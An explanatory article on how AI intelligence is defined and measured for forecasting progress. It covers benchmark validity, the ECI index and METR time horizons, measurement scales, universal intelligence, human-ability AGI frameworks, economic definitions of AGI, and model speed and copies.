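# Defining and Measuring Intelligence to Forecast AI Progress

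## What it takes to measure intelligence for a forecast

A forecast of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) predicts a date, or a range of dates, when future systems will be able to do something. The forecaster needs a quantity that has been changing over time and is related to that ability. Because intelligence, the obvious candidate, has no agreed definition or unit, researchers measure narrower things instead, such as test scores or the length of the tasks a system can finish. The choice of measure can determine whether progress appears as a straight line or a steep curve.

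Two widely used charts show the difference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. The evaluation organisation METR plots time horizons instead. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. That chart curves upward, and METR found that an exponential fits the history much better than a straight line.

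Both charts cover Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about ten weeks apart in the winter of 2025–26. The index score rose from 150 to 155, and the time horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719. Each increase represents a similar amount of ordinary progress on its own chart, although the second looks much larger. At 14 points a year, the index takes a little over four months to rise 5 points. The rise from 293 to 719 minutes takes about five months if horizons double every four months, the pace given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Most of the contrast comes from the axes. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is an equal step, the horizon tracks the index closely, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out. Whether AI is advancing steadily or explosively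 therefore depends on how much ability a point or a minute represents.

### From a quality to a score

Any test of ability starts from a construct, the quality one wants to know about. An operationalisation is a rule that turns the construct into something observable and countable, and applying the rule gives a score. For example, a school that wants to know how good its pupils are at mathematics (the construct) might give them an hour to answer twenty questions, with one mark for each right answer (the operationalisation). One pupil gets 14 (the score). That number means little to someone who doesn't know the construct and the operationalisation. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, illustrates this with a report that something "moved 5", which nobody can use without the unit.

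The difficulty of measuring intelligence begins with defining it, before anyone writes a test question. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) distinguishes a background concept, the various things people loosely mean by a term, from a systematised concept, an explicit definition that a test designer can work from. The background concept of intelligence differs by discipline. According to CeSIA, psychologists emphasise measurable cognitive skills, computer scientists look at performance on tasks, and philosophers argue about how intelligence relates to consciousness.

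Tests for AI models go through the same steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as an example. GSM8K's construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its tasks are school math word problems, and its scoring rule accepts only answers that exactly match the stored one.

Using a score takes two inferences, first from the score to the thing tested and then from the thing tested to what we care about. Suppose an employer who needs someone to check accounts sees the pupil's 14. She has to infer that the pupil is good at mathematics, which may be false if he had seen the paper beforehand or if it happened to cover the one topic he had revised. She also has to infer that someone good at school mathematics will be good at checking accounts, a job in which nobody sets the questions and a missed error costs money. With running times, very little inference is needed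 to get from score to ability. A 100-metre time is very close to what people mean by sprinting speed, and a runner who takes 10 seconds is twice as fast as one who takes 20. But a rescue service that hired on sprint times would still have to guess how well the runners would do the rest of the job.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects what the test is meant to measure, and the evidence for it is patchy in AI tests. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models from leading conferences up to 2024. Of the articles, 78% defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Scores can also mislead for mundane reasons. If a test reuses questions from an exam that bans calculators, the examiners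 will have picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score will not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. About a fifth of the tests require a particular output format, and a model can lose marks for the format alone.

A test that doesn't measure the ability it is named for can still predict the event of interest, provided that the relation between score and event holds as models change. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that the lack of construct validity makes many such tests largely useless, which seems too strong for forecasting. The proviso is a serious one, though, because developers can break the relation between score and event by training for the score. Epoch AI describes the extreme case, "benchmaxxing", in which developers chase high scores while their models lag in the abilities that the tests are supposed to reflect.

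The inference from ability to real use can also fail. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example from law. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because the tools based their answers on retrieved documents, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Reynolds argues more broadly that two sound studies don't necessarily support each other. A test may show that a model can answer new questions of the same kind as the old ones, and a law firm may show that its lawyers do good work with an AI tool. The test result doesn't support the firm's result until someone shows that test scores predict how well lawyers work with the tool.

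Epoch AI ran into this gap with its own index, the ECI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the organisation's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top the ECI. The index may still have ranked the models correctly, but a reader cannot tell from a top score which jobs the model can do.

### What each kind of scale permits

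Even a valid score supports only some kinds of claim, depending on its scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the usual classification of scales. It has three types, besides numbers used only as labels, like those on football shirts, and temperature can illustrate all three.

Someone without a thermometer can order three bowls of water from coldest to hottest by touch. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 gives an ordinal scale, which records only their order, so 1, 5 and 90 would work just as well. A Celsius thermometer gives an interval scale, which has equal steps, so the rise from 20 to 40 degrees is twice the rise from 10 to 20. But its zero is a convention, so water at 60 °C is not twice as hot as water at 30 °C, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts from a true zero. The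 same two temperatures are 333 and 303 on the Kelvin scale, a difference of about 10%.

| Scale | Temperature example | Claim it permits | Changes to the numbers that lose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Cold, warm, hot | "Better" | Any that keep the order |
| Interval | Celsius | "Twice the gain" | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant |
| Ratio | Kelvin | "Twice as good" | Multiplying by a positive constant |

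A forecaster needs only an ordinal scale to say that one model is better than another. Saying that progress has sped up requires an interval scale, because it compares one gain with another, and saying that a model is "ten times as capable" requires a ratio scale. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales". He tolerated psychologists averaging such scores anyway, because this often gave fruitful results, but he advised caution about the conclusions.

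A number can also be on a ratio scale as a count but on a weaker scale as a measure of the construct. A pupil who scores sixty marks has twice as many as one who scores thirty, but is not necessarily twice as good at mathematics. Likewise, task length in minutes has a true zero, but equal multiples of task length need not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as their human completion time goes from 2 minutes to 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

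### The four parts of a dated forecast

A forecast with a date in it has these parts:

- The target is the event or ability in question, stated clearly enough that people could agree on whether it had arrived.
- The indicator is a measured quantity that stands in for the target.
- The trend is a rule for carrying the indicator into the future.
- The threshold is the value of the indicator at which the forecaster expects the target.

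For example, the target could be an AI that can do a software project that would take a skilled engineer a month, and the indicator could be the 50% time horizon. A month of work is about 167 hours, which can serve as the threshold. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so the horizon has to double log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up in 2024. At that pace, the horizon would reach the threshold in spring 2028, or in May 2027 if it doubled every four months.

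Because the horizon is growing exponentially, the choice of threshold has a limited effect on the forecast date. If the right threshold is ten times higher, the date is 3.3 doublings later, which is 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one. If the horizon grew linearly, the same error would make the wait more than ten times as long.

Past data do not show which trend to use. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked their predictions against later ones. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. For both the index and the logarithm of the time horizon, two straight lines predicted the later results well, with a steeper line for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and a shallower one for other models. Several accelerating curves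 also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

Whether 167 hours is the right threshold also depends on how well test results predict performance on real work. METR warns that its human testers resemble new hires or outside contractors, who know little about the project, and that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. A model with an 8-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced professional does in a working day. The chart doesn't show how far to raise the threshold to cover real engineering projects, so the forecaster has to decide.

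### Benchmarks and saturation

Most indicators come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can compare results from 2024 and 2026 and measure a trend. But a benchmark is only useful for this until it saturates, which happens when the top models score too high for researchers to tell them apart. Scores then level off near the maximum, even if the models keep improving.

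Time horizons have no maximum score, but the tasks used to measure them can still become too easy for the strongest models. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set, and by August Epoch AI was describing the measure as saturated. The 167-hour threshold in the illustration was therefore far above what the indicator could reliably measure. In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast gains in abilities relevant to AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them.

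In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two of the organization's benchmark developers take a calmer view of saturation. The podcast also discusses how AI can help build new tests faster. New tests solve only part of a forecaster's problem, because each replacement starts a new series of scores that someone has to link to the old one before there is a trend to extend.

Many benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, such as writing a formal proof or code that has to pass tests. Automatic checks take few resources and are consistent. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

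### How developers make current models

Automatic checking also matters in training. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers began using this stage more heavily with the reasoning models of late 2024. Developers and users run the trained model as an agent through software called a scaffold, which gives it tools, returns the results of its actions and lets it work through many steps. METR chooses a scaffold for each model before an evaluation, so a time horizon describes the model and scaffold together, whereas prediction error describes the base model alone.

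Reinforcement learning suits coding and mathematics because a computer can score the attempts. Newsroom America explains that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up, but cautions that the metrics with a clear acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that harder-to-verify work may not have kept pace. A forecaster who extends a trend from verifiable tasks to something like good scientific judgement may well predict too early a date.

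### Five capacities and three overall measures

Researchers divide up the broad idea of intelligence in many ways. Five capacities bear most directly on forecasts:

- Speed: how fast a system works, and how many copies of it can run at once.
- Creativity: how well it produces ideas that are both new and valuable.
- Reasoning: how well it reaches sound conclusions, including on questions that call for judgement.
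- Data acquisition: how well it obtains new information and learns from it.
- Research capacity: how much of the work of research, and of AI research in particular, it can do.

Three further measures try to sum up a model in one number:

- A capability index, such as the ECI, combines results from many benchmarks.
- Task length, or the time horizon, expresses ability in hours of human expert work.
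- Prediction error, or pretraining loss, is a base model's average error in predicting text that it has not seen.

Whether the capacities are separate is partly an empirical question. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the standard test. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and each should correlate less strongly with scores on something unrelated, such as geography trivia (discriminant validity). Otherwise there is little reason to think the benchmarks measure mathematics in particular.

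Benchmark scores correlate highly even across different subjects, and Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. Companies may be working on each subject separately and making sure every release improves on all of them, or models may have an underlying general ability, somewhat like IQ in humans. The explanations lead to different forecasts for work that no benchmark covers. With a general ability, models would improve at that work too, but otherwise they would lag until a company decided to train them for it.

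## Definitions of machine intelligence and the tests built on them

A forecast of when AI will reach "general" or "human-level" intelligence needs a definition of which systems qualify. The main proposals define intelligence as achieving goals in many environments, as matching the abilities of a person, or as doing most economically valuable work. A computer that can only play chess meets none of these definitions. The definitions give different results in less extreme cases, such as a system that could do any desk job but has no body.

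### Achieving goals across environments

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered about 70 definitions of intelligence in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Many of them describe an individual that interacts with its surroundings, succeeds at some goal, and adapts when the goal or the surroundings change. Legg and Hutter condensed these features into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned that phrase into a formula:

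Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
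- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The coins and the rules are the environment, the guesses are the actions, and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. The formula counts this learning only through the extra reward it brings, whereas the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

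The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, halving the weight with each extra bit of program. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. Earning half the possible reward in the 10-bit environment therefore adds about 500 times as much to the score as earning all of it in the 20-bit one. The weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

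IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very low Υ. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude program that tallies which actions have earned reward would score higher. Deep Blue's low score fits the common view that it was not generally intelligent. But Legg and Hutter also concede that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the human senses. If so, Υ would be an odd standard for human-level AI.

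Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and each requires K, the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Finding a 500-bit program for an environment shows only that K is at most 500. Ruling out a shorter one would require running every shorter program, but some of those would run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow.

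K also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the language the programs are written in. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe in one language may take 40 in another. The gap is limited because a translator program of fixed length can convert one language into the other, but a 20-bit gap changes an environment's weight about a millionfold. Legg and Hutter accept that a different reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine is simple, but they had no elegant way to remove it.

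Legg and Hutter defend their measure, Υ, by arguing that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, even though any real check covers only some regularities. To approximate Υ, Legg and Hutter suggest generating programs at random, testing the agent in the environments they describe, and weighting the results. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can approach the true value without ever showing how close it has come.

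The weighting is a more serious problem for forecasting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Most people want forecasts about environments such as hospitals and law firms, which would take extremely long programs to describe and so have almost no weight in the sum. An AI could become much better at hospital work with hardly any change in its Υ.

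### Matching human abilities

Most practical attempts to measure general intelligence start from human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. The paper adapts ten broad abilities from the theory and makes each worth 10% of the total score, so 100% means AGI.

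| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

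Long-term memory storage is the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Tasks that test it include recalling the gist of a story and applying a user's preferences over time without a reminder. Retrieval covers how fluently and accurately a system recalls stored knowledge, so a model that invents facts scores lower on retrieval.

OpenAI released the two models about two and a half years apart, so the total rose by about 12 points a year. At that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029. The scores in individual domains give little support for this extrapolation. Storage, retrieval and speed account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, and none of the three improved between the models, so more than half of the remaining gap has no upward trend to extend. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the domains equally to reward breadth, and different weights would give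 a different date.

Legg, who devised the universal formula with Hutter, has since worked at Google DeepMind on a framework that compares AI systems with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms.

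This produces a profile of scores across the ten faculties instead of a single total. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the median person in any faculty to struggle in at least some real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Percentiles are useful for forecasting when AI will overtake people, but they can't measure progress after that, because no system can outperform more than 100% of the sample.

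The two frameworks also treat speed and tools differently. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks, and recommend measuring it separately. They would test a whole system, including any built-in tools, so a model that comes with a searchable notebook might do well on memory even if it would fail without one. They admit that this is like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

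Their paper profiles only hypothetical systems, so forecasters can't get a trend from it. Half of the faculties also lack good tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, rates real AI systems on nine scales in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025). Six cover mental and social abilities: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (with critical thinking) and memory (with knowledge and learning). The other three are vision, manipulation (the handling of objects) and robotics. Each scale runs from level 1, for problems that AI has already solved, to level 5, for performance that reproduces every aspect of the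 human ability. The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine as a possible benchmark for AGI. Many of these abilities have no adequate formal test, so the ratings rely partly on expert judgement.

In ratings that experts settled in November 2024, the OECD placed the most advanced language models at roughly level 3 for language and GPT-4o at level 2 for social interaction. For problem solving, language models could understand problems stated in everyday words, a level 3 skill, but they were brittle and closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle. These ratings predate most reasoning models, so they are now useful mainly as a baseline. The levels are also ordinal, so the time taken to go from level 2 to level 3 doesn't indicate how long level 4 will take.

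Whether a system meets a definition of machine intelligence depends on which human abilities the definition includes. A system that could do any desk job but had no body could count as AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues, who leave out physical skills. It would fall short of the OECD's benchmark, which includes manipulation and robotics and requires a body for the highest level of social interaction. Forecasting when AI will meet the OECD's benchmark therefore also requires forecasting much of robotics.

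### Predicting success from the demands of a task

A profile of abilities is more useful to a forecaster if it predicts which tasks a system can do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) rates tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two, volume and atypicality, cover features that can make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. For example, getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more mathematical skill.

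For each scale, a written guide describes what a task at each level from 0 to "5 or above" demands, and a language model uses the guides to rate every question. In one puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver has to work out where Sally will look. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, the same cut-off as in METR's 50% time horizon.

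Separate scales matter because averages can hide a shortfall on one of them. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2, even though the model's average ability (2.25) is higher than the task's average demand (1.25).

In the paper's 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models on them. They then trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate, from the ratings alone, whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. For comparison, they trained a language model to make the same prediction from the question's text. The figures below are AUROCs, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the tested model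 got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does using the tested model's average score, because that score is the same for every question.

| What the predictor had to handle | Using demand ratings | Using question text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Demand ratings predict performance on unfamiliar tasks better than the task text does, which is what a forecaster needs. Their predictions are still worse on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the AUROC falls from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, the preprint reports a fall from 0.88 to 0.83. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o,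 but this is a different measure from the preprint's 0.88.

Some of this predictive power has little to do with ability. The supplement to the *Nature* paper shows that volume, atypicality and the difficulty of guessing an answer predict success fairly well by themselves. The battery also contains few tasks that require a model to act and adapt over many steps, so the results are weaker evidence about AI agents.

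The scales have a clear advantage for tracking progress because a model's ability score comes from its own results and does not shift when researchers add other models to the comparison. The scales are weakest at the top, where forecasters most need precision. The battery has very few questions rated 5 or above, and the best models still answered a fair share of them, so ability scores above 5 depend on extending a fitted curve. Zhou and colleagues anchor that curve by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20.

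### Whether human abilities are too parochial a yardstick

Legg and Hutter object that even good intelligence tests are anthropocentric, because they cover only the abilities people consider important for human intelligence. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll groupings reflect which scores rise and fall together among people, and the same abilities may not go together in machines. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed of little use for understanding AI, yet the two make up a fifth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*. Tests based on human abilities may also miss abilities that no person has. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that AI systems will have cognitive processes that humans lack, and that some parts of human cognition will be irrelevant to AI.

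The OECD replies that human abilities change very little, so they give a stable standard for measuring AI, which changes quickly. People have also organised jobs and schools around human abilities, so comparing AI with them is directly relevant to forecasts about work and education. The universal alternative is not neutral either, because someone has to choose the reference machine and justify giving more weight to simple environments.

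This reply is convincing for forecasts about AI taking over human work, but weaker for forecasts about AI's effects on science or security. A system with no social skills and a poor memory could still discover drugs or break into computer networks, so a forecaster who expected those effects only once AI matched an educated adult in every domain would predict them too late.

### Doing most economically valuable work

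OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition avoids deciding which mental abilities matter, and it is tied to something that governments and companies already measure. But someone still has to decide how to add up different kinds of work, and the obvious unit, money, depends on prices.

Suppose an economy has 60 care workers who earn £20,000 a year each and 40 programmers who earn £80,000. An AI that outperforms all the programmers and none of the care workers can do 40% of the jobs, but 73% of the work measured by wages, because the programmers earn £3.2 million of the £4.4 million total. If competition from the AI then cuts the price of a programmer's yearly output to £10,000, and the amount of each kind of work stays the same, programming is worth £400,000 out of £1.6 million. The AI can then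 do only 25% of the work by value, so it no longer meets the definition, although its abilities have not changed.

The result also depends on what counts as work. If unpaid work such as cooking and looking after children at home counts, the threshold is further away for an AI without a body. If only remote office work counts, it is much closer. The list of jobs can also change. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and machines now outperform people at most of the farm work of that time. The words "highly autonomous" exclude machines like the combine harvester, which nobody calls generally intelligent, but they leave open whether future AI has to outperform people at today's jobs or at whatever jobs people have by then. These details matter in practice because experts' forecast dates shift with the definition in the survey question.

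"Outperform" also leaves out cost. An AI that drafts better contracts than a lawyer but costs ten times as much outperforms her, yet few firms would replace her with it. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid these problems by measuring what they call human-level AI rather than economy-level AI, and they warn that their score does not directly predict automation.

Researchers can connect the two approaches by asking which abilities each job requires. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) does this by comparing the OECD's ratings of AI capabilities with the requirements of different occupations. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, AI's current abilities most closely match the requirements of office and administrative support jobs.

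### One system scored three ways

Suppose one system scores 100% in nine of the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* and zero in long-term memory storage, while another scores 90% in all ten. To compare the jobs they could do, suppose there are 100 desk jobs, each of which requires a score of at least 80% in every ability it uses. All 100 jobs use the nine abilities other than long-term memory storage. Seventy of them, such as managing a project, also require remembering new things from one week to the next. The remaining 30, such as translating unrelated documents, start afresh with each task.

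| Scoring rule | Perfect except for memory storage | 90% in every domain |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten domains | 90% | 90% |
| Lowest domain | 0% | 90% |
| Share of the 100 jobs | 30% | 100% |

The average does not distinguish the two systems, although one can do more than three times as many jobs as the other. The lowest score does, but it makes the forgetful system look useless even though it can do 30 jobs. The share of jobs is the most informative of the three measures for forecasting employment, but it is also the hardest to calculate, because it requires knowing what each job involves and whether a worker can compensate for a weakness. If a searchable file of notes is enough for 40 of the 70 jobs that need memory, the forgetful system can do 70% of the jobs and passes the "most work" threshold with no change to the underlying model.

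The scoring rule also changes the trend. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero in their lowest domain, so a score based on the lowest domain shows no progress between 2023 and 2025, while the average more than doubled. But the average can understate progress when one ability is holding a system back. If developers gave the forgetful system a perfect memory, its average would rise only from 90% to 100%, while the share of jobs it could do without notes would rise from 30% to 100%.

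## Speed and the number of copies

Speed is the easiest of the five capacities to measure, because time has a true zero. The difficulty is that people use the word for four different quantities:

- Delay, or latency, is the time between sending a request and receiving the start of the answer.
- Output rate is how much text the model produces per second once it has started.
- Completion time is how long the model takes to finish a whole task.
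- Throughput is the total work that all the running copies of a model finish in a given period.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of results from an independent testing company, covers Anthropic's strongest public model at its highest effort setting. The model takes 232 seconds to start its answer and then writes 103 tokens a second. (A token is a word or part of a word, averaging about three-quarters of an English word.) It takes 44 minutes per task on the company's tests, while the median for comparable models is 13 minutes. It ranked first of 74 models for overall score and 72nd of 73 for completion time.

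Most of the delay is thinking time. If Fable 5.2 writes its reasoning at the same 103 tokens a second, it generates about 24,000 tokens before the reader sees any of the answer.

Adults typically read English prose at about 240 words a minute and type at about 40. Fable 5.2 writes about 4,600 words a minute, which is 19 times the reading speed and 115 times the typing speed. Models read much faster than they write, because they process input tokens in parallel but write output tokens one at a time. Epoch AI timed several models on inputs of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens with reasoning switched off. For Claude Sonnet 5, every extra 10,000 tokens added about 0.13 seconds to the delay, however long the input already was. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the increase was 0.14 seconds at 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds at a million.

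| Task | Person | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Read 7,500 words | About 31 minutes | 0.13 seconds (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| Write 500 words | About 12 minutes of typing | 6.5 seconds, after a delay of nearly 4 minutes (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The first row makes the model look better than it should. Epoch AI prompted the models to reply with the single word "OK", so the test measured how fast they take in text, not how well they understand it.

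### Why speed is a poor guide to intelligence

The same model can run at different speeds. Providers usually process many customers' requests together on the same chips. If they give each request a larger share of the hardware, the answer comes sooner and costs more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode in which the same model, with the same abilities, produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

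A faster model isn't necessarily more capable. In an earlier snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, Mercury 2 was the fastest model, at 939 tokens a second, but Claude Opus 5 had the highest score.

Among people, quick reactions are only weakly associated with high scores on intelligence tests. The correlation for simple reaction time is usually about 0.2 to 0.3 in size, so reaction time accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Hendrycks and colleagues still include speed in their AGI score, as ten parts worth 1% each. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned the marks for reading, writing and arithmetic, but none for the other seven parts, which include reaction times and moving a mouse pointer. A model gets no extra credit for reading thousands of times faster than a person, since reading speed is worth at most 1%.

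### Thinking longer to answer better

Many developers let users choose how long a model thinks. At its lowest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.1 began its answers after 2.3 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis. Higher settings take longer and usually score better, but the gains shrink. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 in September, going from the second-highest setting to the highest raised its score from 65 to 66 and its cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. On a later version of Artificial Analysis's index, which uses different tests, the second-highest setting scored highest.

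A new model can be both faster and more capable than an older one. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task in simulations. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Forecasters therefore need to take a model's score and its speed from the same setting, because no system has both the score of the highest setting and the delay of the lowest.

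### From copies to equivalent workers

Developers can copy a trained model for almost nothing, although they need hardware to run each copy. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff expected the first very intelligent machine to be expensive to train and the next one to be cheap, because owners could transfer the first machine's memory to it.

Forecasts often convert copies into a number of human workers:

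equivalent workers = copies × relative speed × (AI hours ÷ human hours)

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each does a certain job ten times as fast as an employee. Each copy works all 168 hours of the week, which is 4.2 times the employee's 40. Together the copies do the work of 1,000 × 10 × 4.2 = 42,000 employees.

The relative speed in this formula has to come from task completion times. If a skilled person takes three hours on a task that Fable 5.2 completes in 44 minutes, the model is only about four times as fast at that task, even though it writes over a hundred times as fast as a typist. Using its writing speed in the formula would overstate the size of the workforce almost thirtyfold.

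The number of copies depends on the hardware and on how well the software uses it. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses models in which AI labour equals computing power multiplied by computational efficiency. If engineers halve the computation that each task needs, the same chips do twice the work, by running either more copies or faster ones.

The formula assumes that each copy works as well as the employee. If half of the output is useless, the number of equivalent workers falls from 42,000 to 21,000, and someone still has to find the useless half. If people spend five minutes checking each hour's worth of work, 42,000 equivalent workers need 3,500 full-time checkers.

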